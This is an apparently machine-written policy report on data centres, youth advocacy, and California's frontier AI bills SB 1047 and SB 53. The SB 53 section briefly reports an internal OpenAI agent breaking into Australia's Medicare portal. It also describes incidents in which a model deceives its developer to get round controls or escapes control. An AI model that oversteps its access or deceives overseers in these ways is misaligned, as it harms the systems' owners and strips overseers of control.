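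The situation is quite different in the United States, where many of the data centres are. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that data centres used 4.7% of the country's electricity in 2024 and will use 11.8% in 2030. They would account for a third of the growth in national demand over those six years. The forecast is uncertain, ranging from 521 to 843 TWh for 2030, and assumes that current trends continue. A collapse in AI investment or a ban on new data centres would change it.

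Individual states may see larger effects. *Climate Activists Take on a New Foe* (Yoder, 2026) reports that gas plants built to supply data centres in Washington could add 13.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about 14% of the state's current emissions. Residents who fear for the state's climate target may well be right, even though AI is far from causing most of the world's warming.

Giving up chatbots would do little about any of this. The IEA calculates that if a simple AI text query replaced every ordinary internet search, the queries would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of data centres' electricity consumption, though generating video or running AI agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request. How utilities generate the power matters much more than whether a student uses a chatbot for help with an essay.

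Campaigners' figures for water need more care. Food & Water Watch's *National Data Center Moratorium Letter* (2026) tells Congress that tripling the number of US data centres would take as much water as 18.5 million households use, "simply for cooling the computer servers". That figure is hard to reconcile with an earlier edition of the study by Smith and colleagues' laboratory, which estimated that US data centres themselves consumed about 66 billion litres in 2023, roughly what 160,000 households would use at 300 gallons a day each. Generating the data centres' electricity took about 800 billion litres more, so the letter's figure probably includes water used at power stations. If so, switching to wind and solar power would save much of the water and cut emissions. A large data centre can still strain a dry town's water supply, whatever the national total.

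### What youth climate groups have asked for

The letter to Congress, dated 11 June 2026, calls for a national moratorium on approving and building data centres until there are adequate regulations. More than 500 groups signed it, including youth climate groups such as Sunrise NYC, Sunrise New Haven and Fridays For Future NYC, a local branch of the movement that grew out of Thunberg's school strikes.

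The national Sunrise Movement did not sign. Its members became famous in 2018 for storming Nancy Pelosi's congressional office to demand a Green New Deal, a programme of public investment in clean energy and jobs. Aru Shiney-Ajay, its executive director, told Yoder that local groups were trying to stop data centres in Dallas, Denver, Pittsburgh and Lansing, Michigan. She said that data centres could be a disaster for the climate without policies to limit their effect. In May 2026, the movement's home page listed campaigns on immigration enforcement, elections and a Green New Deal for communities, but none on AI or data centres, so most of Sunrise's work on the subject seems to be local.

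Environmental groups disagree about the moratorium. The Sierra Club, which did not sign the letter, says that companies can and should run data centres on renewable energy. Thomas Meyer of Food & Water Watch replies that this only moves clean power from one user to another. He cites Amazon outbidding a Washington utility for the output of a large solar farm in Oregon. Meyer's argument is strongest where new wind and solar farms are slow to build. If Amazon's money paid for a solar farm that nobody would otherwise have built, other users would lose nothing.

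There is little evidence that youth climate groups have backed a frontier AI bill. The moratorium letter mentions job losses, social instability and the concentration of economic power, but not catastrophic risk or any of the state frontier laws. Shiney-Ajay's remarks to Yoder were about energy and emissions. A local chapter may have signed on as a supporter of a bill, but these groups have not made frontier regulation a prominent demand.

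One bill in Congress does combine the two causes. A March 2026 press release from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, presents it as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June. It would stop the construction and expansion of data centres until Congress passes comprehensive legislation on AI's economic, environmental and safety effects, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

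Climate activists and people who fear losing control of AI could both support that bill, because developers need data centres to train more capable models. They might disagree about when to lift the moratorium. A data centre that ran entirely on new solar power would satisfy the Sierra Club's climate objection, but the models trained there could be as dangerous as any others. An audit of a developer's safety framework would not reduce its emissions.

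Activists have moved between the climate and AI causes more readily than demands have. Saul Levin directed campaigns for the Green New Deal Network, a coalition that closed at the end of 2025. By then he had started a group chat for opponents of data centres, and by mid-2026 it had about 350 members in 40 states. In Seattle, the climate group 350 Seattle joined a successful campaign for a citywide moratorium on large data centres. A local organiser told Yoder that the campaign was a good way for people who felt powerless about climate change to get involved, because it had a definite outcome and they could watch the city council vote on it.

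Opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 data centres, worth nearly $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. Only some of them were climate activists. In Gallup polling, 63% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats opposed building data centres in their area, and many of them may have been thinking of noise or electricity bills.

### Why Encode gave up its volunteers

In 2023, youth groups working on technology were considering the climate movement's methods. Zamaan Qureshi, who co-chaired the youth coalition Design It For Us, had been in touch with climate activists and with March for Our Lives, the student campaign for gun control. Revanur told Politico that AI's risks could justify "more confrontational" measures and that Encode Justice expected to expand direct action because it had "youth on the ground".

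Encode became a professional lobby. It had 1,000 members, all under 25, when it published the 2030 call, and in May of that year, Revanur (2024) was still publicising work by its US chapters. By mid-2026 Encode described itself on its website as "a small advocacy team" and listed ten staff, including a general counsel and a director of California policy. Three of the five people who wrote *AI 2030* were among them.

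Revanur told 80,000 Hours that networks of unpaid school and university students were very hard to build. They could produce a burst of phone calls to a member of Congress or activity in a particular state, but she found it hard to turn this into political results, and the drawbacks came to outweigh the benefits. She also said it was almost impossible to claim honestly to be "the voice of the people", because views on AI are varied and often half-formed. Encode now brings together groups that already have firm views, such as parents campaigning for children's safety, and lets them speak for themselves.

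This account is plausible, but it comes from the person who made the decision. Encode's work also favoured a small staff. A group that co-sponsors a bill, as Encode did in California, needs people who can read amendments overnight and be in Sacramento the next morning, which a 17-year-old with exams cannot do. Students are better suited to turning up in large numbers, which the strategy Encode chose seldom required.

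The change had drawbacks. Ten lobbyists are unlikely to give classroom talks to thousands of students, and a teenager who has just become worried about AI has no obvious role on a policy team. Encode may also have lost a source of future staff. The group has also become less international. In 2023 it had members in 30 countries, but it now promises on its website to make AI work "for the American people".

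The timing was also unlucky. Revanur's interviewer pointed out that a grassroots organisation might have been better placed to use the public's growing anger about AI. The campaigns against data centres show that many people will go to meetings about AI, although a data centre planned nearby probably attracts more of them than a rule on safety frameworks would. Nobody knows whether student chapters could have brought many people to meetings about a frontier AI bill.

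In 2023, while still a student, Revanur said that the group should stay in the hands of "a true young person" and that she should not lead it for life, according to The Williams Record's *Sneha Revanur '26, founder of Encode Justice, advocates for youth voice*. Three years later she was still its president. She was still in her early twenties, so this did not conflict with what she had said, but by then the group had no large youth membership from which to choose a successor.

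### Who speaks for the young

The 2030 call says that Encode Justice, with its thousand members, "represents millions of young people across the globe", though nobody elected it to do so. Its members chose to join a campaign about AI, so they were probably more worried about AI than other people their age. The same is true of the roughly 100 youth leaders who backed California's SB 1047. The size of these groups doesn't show what most young people want, though their arguments may be right.

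Surveys with representative samples are a better guide, provided they cover the policy in question. Thorn's 2025 survey of teenagers and young adults is good evidence that sexual deepfakes belonged in the call. But it measured what had happened to young people, not which laws they wanted, so it doesn't show that they support a global authority over frontier AI. The Gallup figures that Yoder reports are about policy, but they compare Democrats with Republicans, not the young with the old.

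Even a survey about frontier AI would need specific questions. A 19-year-old might call for stricter government regulation of AI, use a chatbot every day and oppose any delay to the next model. Asking only whether AI worries people would reveal none of this. Researchers would learn more by asking whether respondents would accept slower progress in return for independent safety checks, and whether they would put frontier rules ahead of help with finding work.

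Another method is to have young people discuss the subject before asking their opinion. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2025) reported on a youth forum in Toronto about AI chatbots. The participants knew the risks from daily use, but they wanted to improve the products. They recommended design changes, stronger safeguards and a say for users. The organisers planned three more forums in 2026 and hoped thousands of other young people would respond to the recommendations online. Discussion gives people time to form a view, which partly addresses Revanur's concern about half-formed opinions. The result may still depend on whom the organisers invite and what they give participants to read.

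The International Organization of Youth ran a summit on AI at the United Nations in August 2026, where a 19-year-old student gave the opening speech, according to a United Nations transcript (2026). Such a meeting gives some young people access to officials, but most of those who attend are already interested in AI, which was also a difficulty with Encode's old membership.

Encode's current approach avoids claiming to speak for a generation, but when the group brings bereaved mothers to meet legislators, the people describing what AI does to teenagers are mostly adults. They have every right to be heard, and a legislator will probably remember them longer than a list of 22 recommendations. But a mother whose son died after confiding in a chatbot may want to keep such products away from children altogether, while the young people in Toronto wanted better ones.

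## The women's groups and unions behind California's vetoed bill, SB 1047

In 2024 Encode Justice co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophes. Its supporters came to include feminists, film stars and several of the state's biggest unions. The National Organization for Women (NOW), a political fund called Fund Her and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in September, after both houses passed the bill. He vetoed it on 29 September.

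### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. It also covered a new version of such a model if the extra training was large enough and cost over $10 million. According to The American Prospect, no known model had cost over $100 million to train when the Assembly voted, so the bill applied to models that companies were expected to build next.

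The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar gravity counted, but harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not.

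Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, and be able to shut it down fully and promptly. The developer would also have had to write a safety protocol describing its tests and the conditions for a shutdown. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause critical harm, and could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk of doing so. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general.

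The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation killed or injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for a later violation. For a model that had just crossed the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would be about $10 million and $30 million. A court could also award damages.

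SB 1047 would have protected employees who told the attorney general or the labor commissioner that their company was breaking the rules or that a model was dangerous. This was one of the bill's broadest provisions, because it applied even to dangerous models too small for the rest of the bill to cover.

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, authored the bill. Its co-sponsors were Encode Justice; Economic Security California Action, a progressive group; and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the nonprofit behind the 2023 extinction statement. The blog Astral Codex Ten, relying on anonymous supporters of the bill, credits Economic Security California Action with the idea for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and others who could not afford their own. The final text included a plan for CalCompute. NOW, Fund Her and SAG-AFTRA can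 claim no comparable provision.

### The letters from NOW and Fund Her

NOW is the largest feminist organisation in the United States, with around 500,000 members, and had already supported bans on sexual deepfakes. Fund Her helped elect 12 progressive women to prominent positions in California in 2022. SB 1047 would have done nothing about deepfakes. The word appears only in the bill's opening summary of existing law, written by the legislature's lawyers.

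The journalist Garrison Lovely obtained both letters for *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom*, published in The Verge on 11 September 2024. NOW's president, Christian Nunes, told him that the group was worried about how unregulated AI could affect women, and that she saw the bill as part of a broader effort to hold big technology companies accountable. On that view, which companies the bill would regulate mattered more than which harms it covered. If California could hold OpenAI responsible for a cyberattack, the industry would find it harder to argue that states should not regulate AI models at all.

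Both groups relied on experts for the claim that AI was dangerous. Fund Her wrote of a race to develop "the first independent thinking AI", after which it would be "too late to impose safety guardrails". The bill depended only on computing power, cost and the risk of critical harm, not on whether an AI could think independently. An organisation without technical staff has to rely on someone else's judgement of the danger, and the hard part is deciding whom to trust. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed it, though some copies of The Verge's report list him as a supporter.

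Valerie McGinty, Fund Her's president, told The Verge that people should listen to experts who cared about their wellbeing over executives who were "skimping on AI safety". That is a fair reason to discount a company's lobbyists, but it doesn't help much when professors disagree with each other, as they did over SB 1047.

Nunes then connected the experts' warnings to NOW's own work, writing that the dangers "would disproportionately fall on vulnerable groups, including women". This is plainly true of sexual deepfakes, but less obvious for the disasters in the bill. Men died of Covid-19 at higher rates than women in most countries, while women did more of the extra childcare when schools closed. An engineered pandemic might or might not follow the same pattern. A long power cut would be worst for people who depend on medical equipment at home, whatever their sex. NOW could have made a good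 case about who does the caring after a disaster, but in the passages that Lovely quotes, Nunes asserts the unequal harm without explaining how it would happen.

Both letters also compared AI with social media. McGinty told Lovely that social media had done "incredible harm" to children and that it was difficult to reverse. ParentsTogether Action (2024), a letter of 17 September from a national parents' group, made the same comparison and added gun violence as another threat on which parents were always "playing catch up".

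The comparison is a good argument for regulating early, because a company with a billion users can resist a law much more easily than one still building its product. Legislators who wait for proof of harm may act too late. It is a weaker argument for SB 1047, because the harm McGinty described comes from millions of children using a product every day, and almost none of it would have counted as critical harm under the bill. A parent who accepted the comparison might reasonably have preferred a bill about chatbots for teenagers.

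In NOW's letter, Nunes also praised Newsom's "courageous support" on reproductive rights, equal pay and paid family leave "in the face of intense lobbying pressure", and reminded him that women had repeatedly voted for him partly because of that support. The praise implied that a veto would be a departure from his record. The reminder was also a mild threat, though it could only concern some later election because Newsom could not run for governor again.

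Women supported the bill slightly more than men did. In a July 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, 60% of women supported it and 15% opposed it, compared with 57% and 24% of men (AIPI, 2024). But AIPI didn't ask whether the bill would change anyone's vote. Newsom presumably knew that a woman who had supported him because of abortion rights was unlikely to abandon him over the auditing of AI models.

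Unlike NOW, the California chapter of the National Association of Women Business Owners opposed the bill, in a letter to the Assembly on 22 August (English, 2024). LaVada English, its president, argued that the bill would expose women who used AI in their businesses to penalties before the industry had agreed on best practices. This seems to be a misreading, because the duties fell on developers and the operators of large computing clusters, not on businesses that only used AI. Her complaint that the bill did not define "unreasonable" risk was stronger. Courts routinely apply similar standards, but they had never applied one to a frontier model.

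### The actors

SAG-AFTRA, which represents about 160,000 performers and broadcasters, stayed out of the debate while the bill was in the legislature, according to Variety. On 9 September, its lobbyist, Shane Gusman, wrote to Newsom that people had used AI to make fake nude and pornographic images of the union's members. He called SB 1047 "a measured first step" towards protecting them and the public.

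The members had good reason to be angry about the images, but the bill would not have removed any of them. The union's general counsel, Jeffrey Bennett, gave a better explanation. He said that actors had experienced the dangers of one aspect of AI firsthand, and asked why the state should not also require basic safety measures for systems powerful enough to cause a mass disaster. He treated the members' experience as a reason to take AI seriously in general, and did not claim that the bill would solve their own problem.

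On 24 September more than 125 actors, directors and other entertainers published an open letter to Newsom. "We voted for you," they wrote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom* (2024). The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill* reported that Hamill and other signatories had publicly backed Newsom when opponents tried to remove him from office in 2021, and that Abrams had given $32,400 to his 2022 campaign. The signatories thanked Newsom for two bills on digital replicas of performers that he had signed a week earlier, and said SB 1047 was about "protecting everyone".

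Dean Ball, a researcher who opposed the bill, thought the actors were poor advocates for it. In a passage reproduced by Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that Encode Justice had recruited more than 100 SAG-AFTRA members who knew little about catastrophic risk and just disliked AI, and that some even dismissed the risk. The comedian Adam Conover gave this some support when he said in a video for the bill that much of the talk of a robot uprising was "fluff and BS and marketing", though he also thought the companies were creating real risks. The sponsors offered online influencers talking points and draft scripts on a campaign page, *Help spread the word!*.

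But someone in touch with the celebrities told The Verge that one of the signatories had written the open letter and that many of them had read the whole bill. The two accounts could both be right about different people. Ball's objection also proves less than he suggests, because an actor can want to restrain AI companies without believing in a robot uprising. It does show that the coalition might have broken up over the next bill if that bill had offered actors nothing.

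### How the sponsors counted their support

On the day of the veto, the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, described "a broad bipartisan coalition" in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). They counted more than 70 academic researchers, over 120 employees of frontier AI companies, over 100 youth leaders and more than 180 artists. They also named NOW, ParentsTogether, the Latino Community Foundation and five union bodies, including the Service Employees International Union and the California Federation of Labor Unions. More than 4,000 people had called the governor's office in September, and more than 7,000 had signed a petition.

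These are respectable numbers for a bill about a technical subject, though 4,000 callers are not many in a state of 39 million people. According to the news report *In Dreamforce 'stunt,' Newsom signs AI bills to rein in election misinformation*, Wiener's press conference in the same month included doctors as well as NOW and youth groups. But the sponsors' list also included the California legislature and "77% of California voters", most of whom had probably never heard of SB 1047 and had not joined any campaign for it.

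The figure came from David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), a May poll of 800 likely voters commissioned by the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm. The interviewers described a proposal to make companies test the most powerful AI systems before release. If the tests showed that a system could help disrupt the financial system, shut down the power grid or create biological weapons, the company would have to add reasonable safeguards or answer to the attorney general.

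The poll question fairly summarised the bill's main idea, but it included no opposing arguments, and the idea would be hard to object to without hearing what the safeguards might cost or why anybody opposed them. The question also described the proposal as it stood in May, before the legislature substantially amended the bill in August. By September, *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), from the bill's co-sponsor Economic Security Project Action, was presenting the result as 77% "favoring the bill".

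The California Chamber of Commerce commissioned a much worse poll in August. Pollsters told respondents that small startups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they did not implement "orders from state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave California. They didn't mention that the bill applied only to models costing over $100 million. The American Prospect reported that 28% of respondents supported the bill and 46% opposed it. Wiener said the question was about "a made-up bill no one is authoring".

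The best evidence comes from a third poll, whose questions Ball wrote with the head of the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) after critics complained about the institute's earlier surveys. The questions described the bill's audits, its new state board and the attorney general's powers, and gave arguments from both sides. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62% of 1,018 likely voters supported the bill and 25% opposed it. When the pollsters told people which politicians, companies and scientists were on each side, 48% agreed with the supporters and 33% with the opponents.

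So the sponsors were right that most Californians liked the idea, even if 77% was too high. But that support was not firm, because it fell to 28% when startups and bureaucrats were mentioned. Newsom could reasonably have expected few voters to punish him for a veto, which made NOW's reminder about women's votes less worrying than a similar reminder about abortion might have been.

### The case against the bill

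Google, Meta and OpenAI each wrote a letter opposing SB 1047. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator ran the most aggressive campaigns, and both hired lobbyists with connections to Newsom. Some Democrats in Congress also opposed it. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who represents San Francisco, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed".

The companies warned that AI businesses would leave California. Wiener replied that leaving would not exempt them, since the bill applied to any covered developer that did business in the state. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the threat "just theater". He was probably right, because a company would have to give up a large market to avoid rules that mostly resembled its own voluntary commitments.

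The California Chamber of Commerce's *Request for Veto* (2024) said that the bill demanded "unrealistic guarantees" and imposed liability "regardless of culpability". Both complaints are hard to reconcile with the final text, which required developers to take reasonable care and directed courts to consider the quality of a developer's safety protocol and how well the developer had followed it. Brookings (2024) noted that possible misrepresentations of the bill had become part of the dispute and influenced the final amendments.

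The argument about open models was more serious. Some developers, including Meta, publish their models' numerical parameters so that anyone can run and modify the models. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whom Pelosi cited as an authority, argued in *Fortune* that the shutdown requirement would devastate this kind of development. The bill's final text required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, so Meta would not have had to disable a model on a student's laptop.

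SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care that modified copies of their models did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Meta cannot supervise what strangers do with a model after publishing it, so a cautious company might have stopped publishing its best ones. Supporters could answer that the law should discourage developers from publishing a model that would help somebody build a biological weapon, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. The two sides disagreed mainly about how likely such a model was, and neither NOW nor SAG-AFTRA could settle that question.

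Other opponents thought the state should regulate how people use AI, not how developers build models. R Street's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) called the regulation of development the bill's fundamental problem. Regulating use works well when a bank uses AI to refuse loans, because regulators can find the bank and fine it. But terrorists would ignore such rules, which is why the bill put duties on developers.

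Pelosi and eight House Democrats preferred to leave AI safety to Congress. Sunny Gandhi, Encode Justice's vice president for political affairs, answered in *Setting the Record Straight* that members of a gridlocked Congress were trying to obstruct a state that was ready to act. In a second letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), the House members acknowledged that the August amendments had improved the bill, but still saw "substantial problems" with its basic design.

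Supporters also pointed to opponents' financial interests. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Li's startup. Pelosi's household held shares and options in four large technology companies, including Google and Nvidia, worth at least $16 million and perhaps as much as $80 million, according to The American Prospect. Some of the bill's backers had a stake in AI too. Elon Musk endorsed it while running the AI developer xAI. Anthropic, another developer, told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs after legislators amended it in response to the company's complaints. Anthropic had requested changes in the summer, while the bill could still be amended, whereas NOW and SAG-AFTRA wrote after the text was final.

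### Newsom's reasons for the veto

The Assembly had passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The Assembly vote was six short of the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto.

Newsom told the Los Angeles Times in mid-September that he had not decided whether to sign the bill, and that with a bill like this it "depends on who the last person on the call was". If he meant it, a late letter could have mattered a lot. But he also said at a technology conference that week that he couldn't "solve for everything", that he was worried about a "chilling effect" on open models, and that he wanted California to keep its dominance in AI.

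In his veto message, Newsom (2024) wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not the system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wrote that any rules should be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

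Governor Newsom also rejected some of his allies' arguments. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that the state might well need to act alone if Congress did not.

Newsom's point about small models has some merit. The bill let a state agency change the computing threshold every year, but the $100 million minimum would have stayed, so a dangerous model that cost $20 million to train would not have been covered. It is still an odd reason for a veto, because nobody prominent was asking for the bill to cover small developers, and covering them would have added to Newsom's worry about innovation. Wiener complained that Newsom had criticised the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so it seems unlikely that the threshold was his deciding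 reason for the veto.

The bill covered whole models because a model that suggests recipes in one conversation can answer questions about pathogens in the next, and its developer cannot know in advance which it will be doing. Newsom overlooked this when he objected that the bill covered basic functions. His demand for evidence is harder to dismiss. In 2024 no AI model had caused anything like a critical harm, and supporters were asking the state to act on forecasts, which they would say is necessary when the risk is mass casualties.

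NOW responded angrily in a statement, *Gov. Newsom Fails to Protect Women*. Nunes wrote that she had heard "these false arguments before", since opponents always called it government overreach to hold technology companies responsible for harm. She accused Newsom of siding with the companies, said this was "not the action of a progressive leader" and concluded that he had failed his constituents. She also brought up social media again, which she said people had used "as a weapon of hate" against women and others.

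Nunes's statement is more about the industry than about the bill. She linked the veto to companies that manipulate the information people see, but SB 1047 would not have prevented that manipulation. A reader who knew the bill only from her statement would probably have thought it was about online abuse.

### What the late letters changed

The letters could not have changed the bill's text, because the legislature had finished with it by 29 August. They also did not persuade the governor to sign the bill. His veto message does not mention women, actors or any of the groups that had written.

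The women's groups and SAG-AFTRA may have made the veto politically harder for Newsom. On the same day, he announced that experts would help the state develop better rules, and he promised to keep working with the legislature. He might not have done so if he had heard only from technology investors. But the bill also had the support of large majorities in both houses, two of the world's best-known AI researchers and dozens of employees of the companies concerned, and pressure from any of them could explain the promise. There is no public record of Newsom or his staff attributing it to NOW, Fund Her or SAG-AFTRA.

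Newsom wrote that he would work with the legislature, federal partners, technology experts, ethicists and academics, but he did not turn to the letter-writers. The first adviser he named was Li, one of SB 1047's best-known critics. The working group's report became the basis for SB 53, so Li had a more direct way to influence the next bill than NOW did.

Some of the actors suspected that Newsom had held a signing ceremony for the digital replica bills at SAG-AFTRA's headquarters to soften the blow of a veto. A person in touch with them told The Verge that some felt he had "played them", though others still trusted him. Whatever his intention, the union was in a weak position because it had wanted those two bills for much longer than it had wanted SB 1047. Having just signed them, Newsom could veto SB 1047 without losing the union's support altogether.

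Advocates continued to compare AI with social media after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In 2025 another coalition, which included the Center for Digital Democracy and Tech Oversight California, made the comparison in a letter asking him to sign SB 53, according to StateScoop's *Advocacy groups urge Newsom to sign California's AI bill*. The coalition may not have taken the idea from the women's groups, since parents' groups had also made the comparison in 2024 and legislators in several states used it independently.

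Wiener said after the veto that he would have welcomed Newsom's criticisms during the legislative process, when the bill could still be changed. The women's groups could also have sought changes then, but by September they could only ask Newsom to sign the bill. In the spring, NOW could have asked for a seat on the nine-member state board that the bill would have created, which had places for experts on weapons and cybersecurity and for the AI industry. It could also have asked for the bill to require developers to test whether their models would make sexual images of real people. Wiener might have refused, since either request would have given opponents something new to attack.

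## How a youth-founded group co-sponsored California's SB 53

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53. It made California the first state with a law specifically on frontier AI, and Newsom called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Encode, which Sneha Revanur had founded at 15, was one of the bill's three co-sponsors. This gave it a place in the negotiations, which NOW and the actors' union did not have when they wrote to Newsom about SB 1047.

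### An expert report and a growing bill

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics and policy experts to lead a working group on frontier AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their final report, published in June 2025, recommended more openness about developers' safety practices, a system for reporting incidents, protection for whistleblowers and independent third-party evaluation. It did not endorse a bill.

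Senator Scott Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January, well before the report was finished. In the spring the bill contained only whistleblower protection and CalCompute, the public computing cluster from SB 1047. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, Encode was already sponsoring it with Economic Security California Action and a newer group, the Secure AI Project. The Senate passed this version 37 to 0.

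On 8 July, three weeks after the report came out, Wiener added rules for frontier developers to the bill. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggested that the report had "perhaps" given him the green light. The report helped him because he could now ask Newsom to sign what Newsom's own experts had recommended. Encode (2025), along with the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, welcomed the changes in a press release the next day. Encode stressed that the bill would turn companies' voluntary commitments into legal duties.

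### What the law requires

SB 53 covers a developer as soon as it starts to train a model that will pass the threshold of 10^26 operations, which includes later fine-tuning. Most duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million. According to the statute, which AGORA reproduces, a large developer must publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. With each new model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. A smaller frontier developer has to publish only basic facts, such as a model's release date and intended uses.

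The law sets no standard for how safe a model must be. A company could comply by following its own weak framework, as long as it made no materially false or misleading statements about the risks.

Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition covers harm caused when a catastrophic risk materialises. It also covers losing control of a model, and theft of or tampering with a model's weights (its numerical parameters), if someone dies or is injured as a result. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls also counts if it happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk.

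This definition leaves out a lot. If a spy copied a company's most powerful model, the law would not require the company to report it until someone was hurt. The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal by an internal OpenAI agent probably would not have been reportable either, because it injured nobody.

The new whistleblower protection covers employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. A frontier developer cannot punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also let these employees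 raise concerns anonymously inside the company and update them every month.

A large developer that breaks the rules on publishing, reporting or following its framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is:

1 ÷ 500 = 0.002, or 0.2% of a year's revenue

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and the law sets no equivalent penalty for smaller frontier developers, even though they must also report incidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group allied with Encode, complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

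### What Encode could do as a co-sponsor

The bill went back to the Assembly's privacy committee on 11 September because of late amendments. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), each side could have two main witnesses, who had two minutes each. Adam Billen of Encode and Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action were the main witnesses in support. Anthropic's representative could only state a name and a position. Billen told the committee that the final amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and others. He also said he had brought 20 high school and college students to Sacramento a few weeks earlier.

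Encode was tiny, as the title of Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025) indicates, but it had hired a professional lobbyist, Lea-Ann Tratten. In Anita Chabria's *Tech bros hate this college student*, a Los Angeles Times column published in the week of the final votes, Tratten said that legislators had once dismissed the group and now gave it "an equal seat at the table" with the technology companies. As Encode's lobbyist, she was not a neutral judge. Critics called the group's members "backpack kids".

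Revanur also told 80,000 Hours that Encode had ensured the law still covered models used only inside a company. She admitted that the co-sponsors "had to negotiate away" independent audits. Readers can check part of each claim by comparing successive versions of the bill.

| | 8 July 2025 | After the committee's July amendments | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | None | Every year from 2030 | None |
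| Assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Public | Public | Confidential summaries to the state, normally every three months |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | None | $100 million | $500 million |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Always reportable | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| New whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees in safety roles |
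| Maximum penalty per violation | Left blank | $10 million | $1 million |

Most of the late changes favoured the companies, but the table simplifies the penalties, and the maximum rose for some less serious violations. Under the July amendments, a developer that unknowingly broke the law without endangering anyone faced a fine of at most $10,000, and could avoid it the first time by correcting the mistake within 30 days. The final law has no grace period and allows a fine of up to $1 million for any violation, although the amount must depend on severity. The California Chamber of Commerce and two trade groups complained that a company could be fined heavily for a paperwork error.

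### How the audits came and went

The 8 July text of SB 53, which Encode applauded, did not require audits. Revanur described the audit requirement as "very central to the bill originally", but that is true of SB 1047, which would have required audits from 2026, not of SB 53.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) added an audit requirement to the bill on 16 July, with Wiener's agreement. Its staff argued that companies checking themselves were like students grading their own exams. The requirement would not start until 2030, so that an auditing industry would have time to develop. The committee approved the stronger bill by 9 votes to 0 despite renewed objections from the tech industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

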